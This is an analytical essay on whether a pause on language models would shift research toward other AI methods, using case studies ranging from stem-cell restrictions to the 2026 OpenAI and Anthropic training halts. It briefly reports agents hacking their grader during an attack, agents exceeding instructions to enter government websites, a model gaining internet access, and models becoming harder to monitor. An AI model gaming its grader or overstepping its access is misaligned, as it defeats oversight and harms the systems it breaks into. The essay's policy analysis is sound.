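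Other AI research gets code, money and hardware from the language model business. *an apple picking model for ai r and d* describes a system from January 2026, built on a language model, that rewrote low-level software used in AlphaFold, a protein model. The new version ran at least 15% faster than the best that human experts had written, and the experts who set the task called it "legit". Other AI research would lose this kind of help if language models disappeared.

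Nvidia publishes its own world models and earns most of its revenue from chips that customers buy largely for language models. It advertised the H100 partly on a feature called the Transformer Engine. A start-up that trains a transformer on video benefits from this chip development without having funded it. If a pause made language models a worse business, the next generation of chips might arrive later for everyone.

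These effects are hard to separate in OpenAI's own figures. Experiments per active experimenter at the company have risen since it began counting in January 2025 and reached a record in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Either wider use of the company's coding agent or more available compute could explain the rise, which OpenAI said coincided with both.

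A pause on training would leave existing assistants available, so researchers on other methods would lose only the improvement that the next models would have brought. Researchers who moved to those methods could make up for that loss. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 1,000 researchers work on rival methods and current assistants make each of them 30% more productive. Without a pause, better assistants would raise that to 60%, and the group would do the work of 1,600 unaided people. With a pause, it would do the work of 1,300, and about 230 newcomers would be needed to make up the difference. The pause would speed up rival methods only if more than that arrived, and would slow them down if fewer did. If a moratorium also took away the existing assistants, the break-even point would rise to 600 newcomers.

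How much existing models would contribute depends on whether they can come up with research ideas as well as write code. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study in which agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions. The researchers who had originally worked on them rejected both results, and the agents lacked creativity and judgment. Agents have quickly got better at the narrower task of improving a given small model. Their scores rose from 9.9% to 23.2% in about six months, according to Import AI's *LLMs training other LLMs* (2026).

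During a pause, the models already on sale would be fast assistants to people who had their own ideas, including the researchers Byrnes worries about. A pause that began after models had learned to invent methods would leave these people with much more capable help than one that began today, because those models would already be on sale.

### How well researchers can replace chips

A pause on language models alone frees both chips and researchers. A limit on chips or on the size of training runs frees only researchers, so it matters whether more researchers can make up for less compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 2 and researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will use about 2% more compute per researcher. If the elasticity is near zero, it will keep nearly the same mix whatever happens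 to prices, because each input is of little use without the other.

The table applies the standard formula to an imaginary laboratory that produces 100 units of research from equal inputs of compute and labour.

| Elasticity | Output if compute halves | Output if compute halves and staff double |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 73 | 115 |
| 1 | 71 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 80 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 |

Losing half its compute hurts the laboratory in every row, but the rows differ in whether hiring can make up for the loss. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is 2.58, doubling the staff more than makes up for it. If the elasticity is zero, hiring doesn't help because the new researchers have no compute to run their experiments on.

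The figure of 2.58 comes from Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked whether AI researchers could keep improving AI without more chips, which is similar to asking whether displaced human researchers could. They collected data on wages, headcounts, chip prices and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper and the companies bought much more of it per employee, which suggests that they could easily swap one for the other.

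Their alternative calculation counted experiments at close to the size of the best current model, instead of raw compute, and gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. Frontier models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. The companies kept paying, as if they had no alternative. So the same data support either the top or the bottom row of the table, depending on whether research needs compute in general or experiments near the frontier.

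Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and for lack of better data they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They say that their results held up in every check, which is a little generous, because calculating the price of compute differently cut the estimated elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89. With an elasticity just below one, compute and researchers are no longer good substitutes. Their finding that the answer depends on what counts as an experiment seems sounder than either number.

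If a narrow pause led a company with the one-to-three split to turn all its training chips over to research, it would have four times as much research compute. With the same staff, and the equal weights used in the table, its research output would rise by a factor of 2.3 at an elasticity of 2.58 and not at all at an elasticity of zero. But the people who had been training the language model would also need other work, and if they joined the research, output would rise even at an elasticity of zero. A low elasticity therefore makes a limit on compute more effective but does little to strengthen a pause that covers only language models.

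The company might instead use its chips to serve customers. A chip that can train a model can also run one, and answering customers' questions brings in money at once. Goertzel expected companies to move their engineers to whatever paid quickly, and the same reasoning applies to chips. The more likely the pause seems to end soon, the more sense it makes to serve customers, tidy up the data for the next run, and wait.

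More effort also yields less than proportional progress. Whitfill and Wu include a penalty for parallel work in their model, since two teams often try the same thing, but they do not estimate its size. If progress grew with the square root of effort, doubling both chips and people would speed it up by about 40%. Later theory has not settled how much limited compute constrains progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments and compute for training as separate possible bottlenecks, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves both to future work.

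### Whether small experiments are enough

Researchers can work around a shortage of large experiments if small ones give reliable answers. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that small experiments are often unreliable for the most important improvements. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms made language model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce that figure by removing one improvement at a time from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed to do equally well.

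Most of the improvements gave less than a twofold gain each. Together they gave less than a tenfold gain, and their value barely changed with size. But compared with the LSTM, an older design that reads text in order and carries a running summary, the transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending that trend to 2023 compute budgets gave an early form of transformer a 352-fold advantage. Better balancing model size against the amount of training text added a further factor of 3.7. These two changes accounted for 88% of the gains the team could explain, on a scale where every tenfold gain counts the same.

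Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. A limit would make it harder to benefit from an idea like the transformer, and harder to recognise one, since in a small test it might look no better than the old method, or even worse. This is some evidence for the second reason Byrnes himself gives on the other side, that researchers may need large runs to learn anything.

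The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the team extrapolated from the results to budgets of about 10^22 FLOP. They acknowledge that a modest error in the slope would change the figure of 352 a good deal. They did not test the reinforcement learning that developers have relied on since 2024. They compared ways of building language models, so we may learn little from their results about how somebody would find a learning rule like the brain's.

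Even taken at face value, the result supports most pause proposals less than it seems to. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would permit experiments more than 700 times as large as the 2023 budget at which the transformer's advantage reached 352, so researchers working below it would still have seen that advantage. Inventing the transformer also took far less compute than the threshold allows. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) estimates that training its larger model took about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or three and a half days on eight chips, and that model immediately beat the best existing translation systems. It took years and a great deal of compute to find out how much else the transformer could do.

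So a limit would have to be very low to stop people from finding the next transformer. A limit near today's frontier would mostly delay scaling it up. A pause restricted to language models would not cause that delay, because a company with a promising world model could train it at any size it could afford.

### The stem-cell restrictions of 2001

Nobody has measured what happens to researchers when a government halts one branch of AI. Several teams have studied a related case in biology, the US restriction on funding for human embryonic stem cell research. These cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, and obtaining them usually destroys an embryo. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed. There were 21 of these, according to *International Stem Cell Collaboration*. The restriction lasted until March 2009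 (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*). It applied only to federal money, so companies, charities and state governments could still fund research on any line.

The economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated the effect in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012). They tracked how often later papers, from the United States and elsewhere, cited the field's founding work, and compared the change after 2001 with the change in similar research that the policy did not affect. They needed this comparison because the field was new and growing everywhere, so counting American papers would not have been enough. If American work in the comparison group doubled while American stem-cell work grew by only 20%, for example, American stem-cell work would be 40% below the level expected without the policy.

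The actual shortfall was 35 to 40%, most of it between 2001 and 2003. American research then recovered, although the policy stayed in force for another five years. The recovery was led mainly by scientists at elite universities and those who worked with partners abroad. Vakili and colleagues used a different comparison and found a brief lag at the start but no significant effect over the whole period. The two studies differ on the size of the fall, but both found that it came early and was followed by a recovery.

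Other funders replaced some of the money the government had withdrawn. *Rationalizing Science* notes that charities took on a larger role, and in 2004 Californians voted for Proposition 71, which set aside $3 billion for stem-cell research. Researchers moved less readily than money did. In *Follow the Money*, Russo (2005) interviewed Oliver Brüstle, a stem-cell scientist in Bonn who worked under even stricter German rules. Brüstle thought about leaving "every day" but stayed.

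For AI, the stem-cell case supports the premise that resources move, but gives less support to the premise that they move fast. American stem-cell research took about two years to get around a fairly mild restriction, and a pause of six months, or even two years, could have ended by then. An indefinite pause would have left years for the research to recover. This fits the calculations of arrival dates, in which other methods were a bigger problem for long pauses than for short ones.

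AI companies would probably adapt more quickly than biologists did. A university laboratory that lost federal money had to write new grant applications, and some had to set up separate rooms and equipment for the work the government would not support. A company can switch its chips to other work the same afternoon, and it doesn't have to persuade a charity to pay. But a language model engineer under a moratorium would have to learn to do something else, while many of the biologists could continue the same research once they found another funder.

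Most of the stem-cell work that moved went to other funders and other countries, so it is better evidence about leakage across borders than about leakage between methods. But another method did appear five years after the restriction began. In 2006, Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells, and in 2007 their group and an American one did the same with human cells. Yamanaka had wanted to avoid using embryos, but he worked under Japanese rules, so the American policy can't have contributed much. Most of the people who had objected to the old method welcomed the new one because it destroyed no embryos.

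## What happened when one kind of AI was restricted

San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in May 2019, and more than a dozen American cities followed over the next two years. Like the stem-cell restrictions, these laws stopped one method but not related ones. They have also lasted long enough for people to find ways around them, whereas the few halts affecting language models have lasted days or weeks.

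### Facial recognition and the police

Facial recognition software finds a face in a picture, and a neural network turns the face into a list of numbers. Developers train the network so that two photos of the same person give similar lists. The program compares the new list with the lists for known people, such as everyone a county has arrested, and shows an officer the closest matches.

No federal law governs facial recognition, though at least a dozen states limit it, Marketplace (2025) reported. Many city laws go further, and San Francisco and Oakland have near-complete bans. The laws restrict use, mostly by police and other city departments, and most have no end date. Companies could keep training better face-matching models and selling them to buyers the laws didn't cover, including police in neighboring counties.

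Police departments soon took advantage of loopholes in facial recognition bans. The Markup examined 17 bans in early 2021 for *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans*. Officials in six of the cities acknowledged loopholes that let police get face search results from other organizations. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts technology run by another government body, and a council member who voted for it under protest told colleagues, "This does not stop facial recognition." Police in Madison, Wisconsin, could use matches from businesses. Police in Easthampton, Massachusetts, could accept matches from other police forces but not from businesses. The police chief in neighbouring Northampton thought both were allowed, but a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) disagreed, because Northampton's law forbids spending any staff time on facial recognition.

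In 2020, San Francisco police sent out a bulletin asking for help identifying a suspect who had fired a gun. A regional intelligence centre ran the photo through face-matching software and sent back a name. The centre runs a face search whenever it gets such a request, and the city's ban does not bind it because it is a partnership of federal, state and local agencies. City officials were angry, although the police said that several officers had already recognised the suspect.

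The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* describes later examples. Police in San Francisco and Austin asked nearby agencies to run searches for them. In 2022, New Orleans limited face searches to certain violent crimes and required trained examiners to check them. But a nonprofit called Project NOLA ran its own network of 200 face-matching cameras on private property, and officers who installed its app got an alert when a camera spotted someone on a wanted list. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests from 2023 onwards. Shortly before the Washington Post published an investigation, the police said they would suspend the alerts.

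In all these cases the police kept using the restricted method, with someone else operating it. This leakage between organisations is more like leakage between countries than a move to another kind of AI.

### Track

Another kind of AI later began doing some of the work of facial recognition. Veritone, a video analytics company, sells a program called Track that follows people without analyzing their faces. An officer specifies a body size, gender, hairstyle, clothes, shoes or a bag, and the program searches recorded video for people who match. It can then piece together a timeline of one person's movements across several cameras. Like facial recognition, Track relies on a trained machine-learning model.

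According to MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police* (2025), Veritone's Track had 400 customers by May 2025, including universities and state and local police departments. Federal prosecutors had begun using it in August 2024. Ryan Steelberg, Veritone's chief executive, said the "whole vision" behind Track was "if we're not allowed to track people's faces, how do we assist" in identifying possible criminals. By his account, Veritone built Track to replace a restricted product.

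The ACLU, which first heard of Track from the magazine, said it was the first non-biometric tracking system the group had seen used at scale in the United States. The ACLU said the tool raised many of the same privacy concerns as facial recognition, along with new ones. Laws on facial recognition often refer to biometric data, which usually means features people can't easily change, such as faces, fingerprints and the way they walk. Clothes fall outside that definition. But Nathan Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, said that someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter has the same profile every day, and that following them across many cameras is "pretty equivalent to face recognition".

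The case is weaker than Steelberg's quotation suggests, for three reasons. First, Jon Gacek, who runs Veritone's public-sector business, gave StateScoop (2024) a different account, in which police wanted a way to follow suspects during riots and retail thefts. Second, Track is also useful where facial recognition is legal, because it works when a mask or a bad camera angle hides the face, so Veritone would probably have found buyers without any bans. Third, MIT Technology Review could not establish whether police had adopted Track in places that ban face matching. Veritone has clients in California, but hundreds of police forces there are free to use facial recognition.

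Track is also only a partial substitute for face search, which suggests a name for a stranger in a photo. Track takes a description of a person and shows where they went, but the police still have to find out who they are. It also lets officers search footage in which no face is visible, which Wessler thought created "a capability that no cop ever had before". If he is right, the privacy harm from Track could exceed the harm the ban removed, a leakage rate above one, though nobody has measured either harm.

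Police took about a year to start getting face matches through other agencies. The other method reached the market within five years of the first ban. Veritone was already releasing an updated version of Track, with vehicle tracking, when StateScoop wrote about it in 2024. Much of the product development in those five years was routine and unrelated to the law. Still, the workaround came before the new method, as in the stem-cell case, where researchers found new funders and foreign partners before anyone found a new method.

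### Whether the bans reduced use

The best evidence that restrictions reduced the use of facial recognition comes from San Diego. From 2012, police there and in about thirty neighbouring agencies photographed people in the street with phones and tablets and searched for their faces in a database of booking photos. They ran about 65,500 scans from 2016 to 2018, according to records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. California then passed a three-year moratorium on facial recognition and other biometric surveillance with police body cameras and similar devices. San Diego shut the programme down when the moratorium took effect in January 2020. The shutdown ended tens of thousands of scans a year, far more than any known workaround could have replaced.

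San Francisco's figures also suggest a low level of use. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies for at least five face searches since the ban, roughly one a year in a city of about 800,000 people. Austin police had received at least 13 such searches since 2020. New York, which had no ban, recorded 9,850 requests for face searches in 2019, about one for every 850 residents. By these figures, New York police used the technology nearly a thousand times as often per resident as San Francisco police.

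That ratio exaggerates the effect of the ban. San Francisco's police had done little more than test the technology before 2019, so there was little use to stop, and New York is an unusually heavy user. The count of five includes only requests that left a record, and police often conceal face searches. An NBC Miami investigation cited by The Markup found that Miami police had used facial recognition to arrest protesters but mentioned only "investigative means" in the arrest reports. Still, San Francisco would need hundreds of hidden searches a year to approach New York's rate. After the 2020 case, a police spokesman told The Markup that the department could not use any identification from facial recognition, though the Post's report shows that some officers kept asking for such identifications.

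A police department that breaks or evades a ban has to ask a favour, hide what it is doing or persuade another agency to take the risk. These obstacles seem to stop routine use, but they don't stop a determined detective with a serious case. A ban can therefore remove most of the activity it covers even when departments find several ways around it. The critics' stronger claim, that restricting one method achieves nothing, is wrong in this case.

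Some of the restrictions have not lasted. California's moratorium expired at the start of 2023, after the legislature failed to extend it. New Orleans banned facial recognition outright in 2020 but allowed limited searches in 2022, and Virginia relaxed a near-ban after a year. Police who dislike a rule can sometimes achieve more by campaigning to change it than by finding another technology.

Lawmakers have tried to write broader rules. Portland, Oregon, included private businesses such as restaurants and shops in its ban, so shop cameras can't be used to get around it. Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying the city over the measure. But Portland's rule covers only faces. A bill in Congress, first introduced in 2020, would also have stopped federal agencies from recognising people by voice or gait, but it never passed, and it probably would not have covered recognising someone by a coat and a backpack.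 No city or state is known to have widened a facial recognition law to include tools like Track. Veritone insists that Track uses no biometrics, according to Biometric Update's *Veritone Track updated to include AI-assisted vehicle tracking at scale*. A law that restricted the use rather than the technology, such as a ban on following people across cameras by any automated means, would avoid that argument.

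### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on such data and did not check users' ages. It also cited a bug that had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding an age check, clearer privacy notices and a form for people to object to the use of their data.

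The order covered one product, so it was much narrower than a pause on a method. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, still worked in Italy, as did GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that also used OpenAI's models. An Italian developer soon launched a substitute called PizzaGPT, which sent people's questions to OpenAI through the company's interface for programmers. Anyone with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country, could use ChatGPT itself.

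Economists saw the block as a natural experiment because it was sudden and affected only one country. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky of Monash University were the first to publish, with *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They followed about 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and compared the change in Italian programmers' output with the change elsewhere in Europe over the same days, to control for anything that affected everyone, such as Easter. They also compared Italian internet use with that of a weighted mix of other countries that had resembled Italy before the block, and found a significant rise in the use of tools for bypassing censorship.

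In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), the same two economists studied a larger group and got different results. In *Beyond Code* (2025), Bonabi, Bana and colleagues examined all open-source developers on GitHub in Italy, France and Portugal. They reported their results as gains from having ChatGPT rather than losses from being without it.

| Study | Developers | Main result |
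|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | About 8,000 | Italian output fell by about half for two business days, then recovered |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Less experienced developers briefly produced more and better code; experienced ones did worse at routine tasks |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | Access raised productivity by 6.4%, knowledge sharing by 9.6% and skill acquisition by 8.4% |

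The first result is hard to believe. ChatGPT was four months old, and many programmers had not started using it. If half of Italian programmers relied on it, that half would have had to stop working completely to halve total output. A smaller fall seems more likely, perhaps because some programmers spent a day or two setting up a VPN or reading about the ban.

The results of the first and third studies are closer than they look when averaged over the whole block. Losing half of two days' output in about 20 working days is a loss of 5%, and going without something that raises productivity by 6.4% is a loss of about 6%. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the studies measured different things in different groups, but both results are consistent with a modest effect on the average developer.

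The studies do conflict on beginners. In the 2024 study, beginners did better for a while without ChatGPT, but Bonabi and colleagues found that novices' productivity gained most from having it. One possible explanation is that a beginner who loses a chatbot at first wastes less time on code that doesn't work, and only later misses the help. The studies also used different samples and comparison countries. None had data on who had used ChatGPT before the block or who kept using it through a VPN, so they measured the effect of living in Italy during the block, which is smaller than the effect of losing the tool.

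The Italian case suggests that if one country imposes a moratorium on using a product that remains available abroad, some of its users will regain access within days. Those users in Italy had little reason to try a different kind of AI, since they could easily get back to the same model. A worldwide moratorium would end access through other countries, but people can now also download capable language models and run them on their own computers.

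We can learn almost nothing from this case about a pause on training, because OpenAI did not have to stop building anything and four weeks is too short for anyone to develop a rival method. It is therefore poor evidence on whether money and researchers would move to other methods.

### OpenAI's two halts

The training pauses of 2026 restricted development itself, but the companies chose to pause and decided which work would continue. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had halted some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: the attack on Hugging Face in July, and early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety rules. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help.

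Deutscher (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold when the two weeks ended. Other training continued, as did the company's products. *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

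OpenAI used the pause to work on security. It isolated its riskiest work more thoroughly from the internet, removed some internal applications and reduced what its systems could access. It also set up small programs called activation classifiers, which detect signs of malicious activity in a model's internal calculations and in its use of tools. They are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds about 20% to the hardware needed to run the monitored models, and it continued after the pause.

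A month later OpenAI stopped more of its work. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that it had halted training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by getting into government websites without permission. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the halt covered training and evaluation, lasted from 20 September to 1 October, and followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training has since run without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

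On 28 September, during the halt, OpenAI also postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against the risk that the model would do things nobody had authorised.

There is no public sign that OpenAI moved chips or researchers into world models or any other rival method during either halt. This is only weak evidence against substitution, because eleven days is too short to redirect a research programme and the company expected to start again soon. OpenAI also wanted the pause, so unlike a company under a legal order, it had no reason to look for a way round it. Goertzel predicted that companies would put idle engineers to work on whatever made money quickly. That doesn't fit OpenAI's account very well, since the company reports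 moving them to security, but the account leaves out most of what its staff were doing.

The halts show that a large laboratory can stop its biggest training runs at short notice and start them again. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in early September that such temporary changes were "a good first step". He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", because a company that sets its own pace can decide for itself when it has done enough.

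### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay was longer. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic would put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic mainly wanted to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights, the learned parameters that a thief would need to copy it. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) reported that he could extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough.

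Pretraining is the text-prediction stage of building a language model. During the pause, Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and could keep improving models that were already pretrained. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause meant anything, since a company that had just finished pretraining some models might spend the next few weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that someone inside would surely expose such a trick. A third pointed out that, according to Amodei's essay, Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. If so, some of the displaced effort went to safety work, which supporters of a pause would want.

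In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discussed a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to set limits according to pretraining loss, the penalty a model gets for predicting text badly. Kaplan noted that this measure misses what a model learns about science and coding in the later reinforcement learning stage. OpenAI's August halt stopped part of that stage, and Anthropic's delay stopped the one before it. In both cases, the nearest substitute for the paused work was another stage of building the same kind of model.

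### The estimate of two to three days

The AI Futures Project, which proposed postponing superintelligence until 2040, estimates that Anthropic's delay would set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Eli Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

The estimate is so low because Anthropic postponed a training run without stopping research. Its researchers can keep testing ideas with their existing models and apply everything they learn when pretraining starts in January. They lose six weeks of help from a somewhat better model. If that model would have made them 6% more productive than the current one, they would lose 0.06 × 42, or about 2.5, days of research over the 42-day delay. (The 6% is invented for illustration, and the model behind the group's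 estimate is much more elaborate.) Researchers could also recover some of the loss by running experiments on any chips that the delay leaves idle.

If the estimate is right, the company recovers between 93% and 95% of the six weeks. Measured in days rather than units of danger, that is a leakage rate of 0.93 to 0.95, none of which comes from a rival method. A pause can lose most of its effect because closely related work on language models continues, even before anyone considers switching to world models.

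Lifland compares the delay with another of Amodei's ideas, a waiting period during which a company may not use a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days for everyone, and Anthropic is trying 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the project's model to estimate how long such a waiting period would delay superintelligence (ASI) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

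| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
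| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

A two-week wait that applies to every model gains more time than a one-off delay of six weeks, because each model arrives a little late to help build the next and the delays add up. Even so, Gould and Bostock think the gains are small because, as before, research continues with the best model already in use, "which is only slightly behind".

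These numbers all come from one model of how AI research might speed itself up, and Lifland stresses that the estimates for the longer waiting period are highly uncertain. His group also thinks companies should stop AI research and development as soon as possible, so it is not a neutral judge of milder measures. But the figure is low mainly because research continued, and that reason does not depend on the details of the model. The gap between the current AI model and the next would have to be very large to turn two or three days into several weeks.

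Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was talking about Anthropic's competitive position, which a delay can hurt even if it barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. The delay also had a security purpose. If Anthropic uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal, an estimate of arrival dates won't include that benefit.

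Anthropic's rivals did not have to stop either. If one of them was about to reach dangerous capabilities first, Anthropic's delay would not change when that happened. Amodei hopes instead for a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices because recruits and customers ask for them. He has seen this happen with other practices, but a costly delay to training is harder to copy than a published safety policy.

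The estimate for six weeks can't simply be scaled up to a long moratorium, because the effect of doing without better models would grow over time. After two years, researchers would be missing several generations of better models instead of one. Multiplying the six-week estimate by 17 ignores this, so the result, a gain of only about six weeks from a two-year halt to pretraining, is too low.

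## Whether the replacements would be safer

Shifting effort from language models to other AI methods adds danger only if those methods are dangerous. Some researchers expect the replacements to be more dangerous than language models, so even a small shift would matter. Others want the shift because they think other kinds of AI could provide most of the benefits with far less danger.

### The case for language-model agents

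Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback, argued in 2023 that agents built from language models are an unusually safe form of powerful AI. Such an agent is a language model inside a program that lets it plan, use tools and act on the results. AutoGPT, an early example, took a goal from the user, prompted the model to divide it into smaller tasks, and gave the model each task in turn. The tasks and results were ordinary text, so a person could read them and stop the program if a step looked wrong.

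Christiano also found it reassuring that language models imitate people. If someone asks one to raise money for a school, it will probably suggest a raffle, because people who write about raising money for schools suggest raffles. A system that has learned only to maximise the money might try any method that could raise more. Christiano thought that language-model agents might become about as useful as people before they started seriously cheating at their tasks. He added that dividing work into readable pieces lets developers reach a given level of ability with a weaker model, which is less likely to deceive the people who train it.

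If he was right, the likely replacements would be less safe than language models. AlphaZero's basis for a chess move is a set of numbers inside a network, and V-JEPA 2 predicts a compressed description that people can't read directly.

Christiano argued for publishing more about what models can do, but he was unsure whether speeding up agents would be good overall. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day now through better agents would slow it by about half a day later, because the easy improvements would already have been used up. He also guessed that a day of safety research would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful. On those figures, the half day gained later would make up for the day lost now (0.5 × 2 = 1). He was similarly ambivalent about many forms of pause.

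One reader replied at the time that companies would get better agents by training the whole system through trial and error on long tasks, which would make its behaviour harder to check. Developers have since done much of this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also tried to hack the program grading them. Serious cheating has therefore occurred, although by then agents were arguably as useful as people at many programming tasks. Models' written reasoning has also become a weaker guide, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without it. Both the UK AI Security Institute (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026) and OpenAI (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026) found signs that models are becoming harder to monitor.

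Christiano's argument is therefore a good deal weaker than it was in 2023. But it was always about how language models compare with the alternatives, and they could become much less readable and still be easier to read than a world model. Finding out whether they are would require running the same tests on both, and few rival systems are yet capable enough to make those tests worth running.

LeCun claims that his designs would be safer. A system that plans with a world model would choose the actions whose predicted results best meet a human-written objective, within human-written limits. But the objective and limits are hard to write. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares the task to drafting a law with no loopholes. People work hard to get around laws that cost them money, and a very capable planner could search for gaps more thoroughly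 than any lawyer.

### A method that gives little warning

Steven Byrnes, who in 2023 judged a pause probably counterproductive, describes a much worse replacement in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). ("Foom" is slang for a very sudden jump in AI ability.) He expects that language models will never reach superintelligence and that a brain-like method will, probably in 5 to 25 years. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning system. Humans invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design that evolved on the savannah.

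Byrnes guesses that training such a system from scratch would take about one gaming graphics card, or a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of that year, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A thousandth of that is 2.5 × 10^21, which a card doing 10^14 operations a second would finish in about 290 days. Twenty cards would take about two weeks. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups worldwide could afford it.

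Byrnes also expects brain-like AI to look useless until very late. Language models quickly become useful by copying what people have written, but he thinks they then have trouble going beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess. AlphaZero needed a lot of training to reach the level of a skilled player, but little more to go far past it. He expects investors and regulators to ignore the new method as long as language models do everything better. He estimates that going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years.

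That would be far less warning than language models have given. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and governments have had six years of products, tests and accidents to learn from, whether or not they used them well. Byrnes also expects the new kind of AI to be more prone to scheming than language models.

One objection, which Byrnes associates with Christiano, is that developers can use speed and copying to make up for other weaknesses. A thousand copies of a mediocre brain-like system, each running much faster than a person, might do useful work long before any of them had good judgment. The world would then have advance warning of the method. Byrnes answers that slow progress requires a bottleneck that takes years to remove, and he can't think of one.

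That is a weak answer, because engineers often discover the bottleneck only when they reach it. Self-driving cars could handle most roads years before companies were willing to remove the safety driver. The brain is proof that an efficient general learner is possible, but it is little evidence of how long the last stage of building one would take. Still, Byrnes's scenario matters even if he has only a modest chance of being right, because it would leave so little time to respond.

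The scenario is dangerous with or without a pause on language models. A pause makes it worse only if it makes the new method arrive sooner. If the last stage takes 30 person-years, 30 displaced researchers could in principle finish it in a year. But Byrnes himself says most of the work comes earlier, in a long and unpromising stage that a company looking for quick revenue has little reason to fund.

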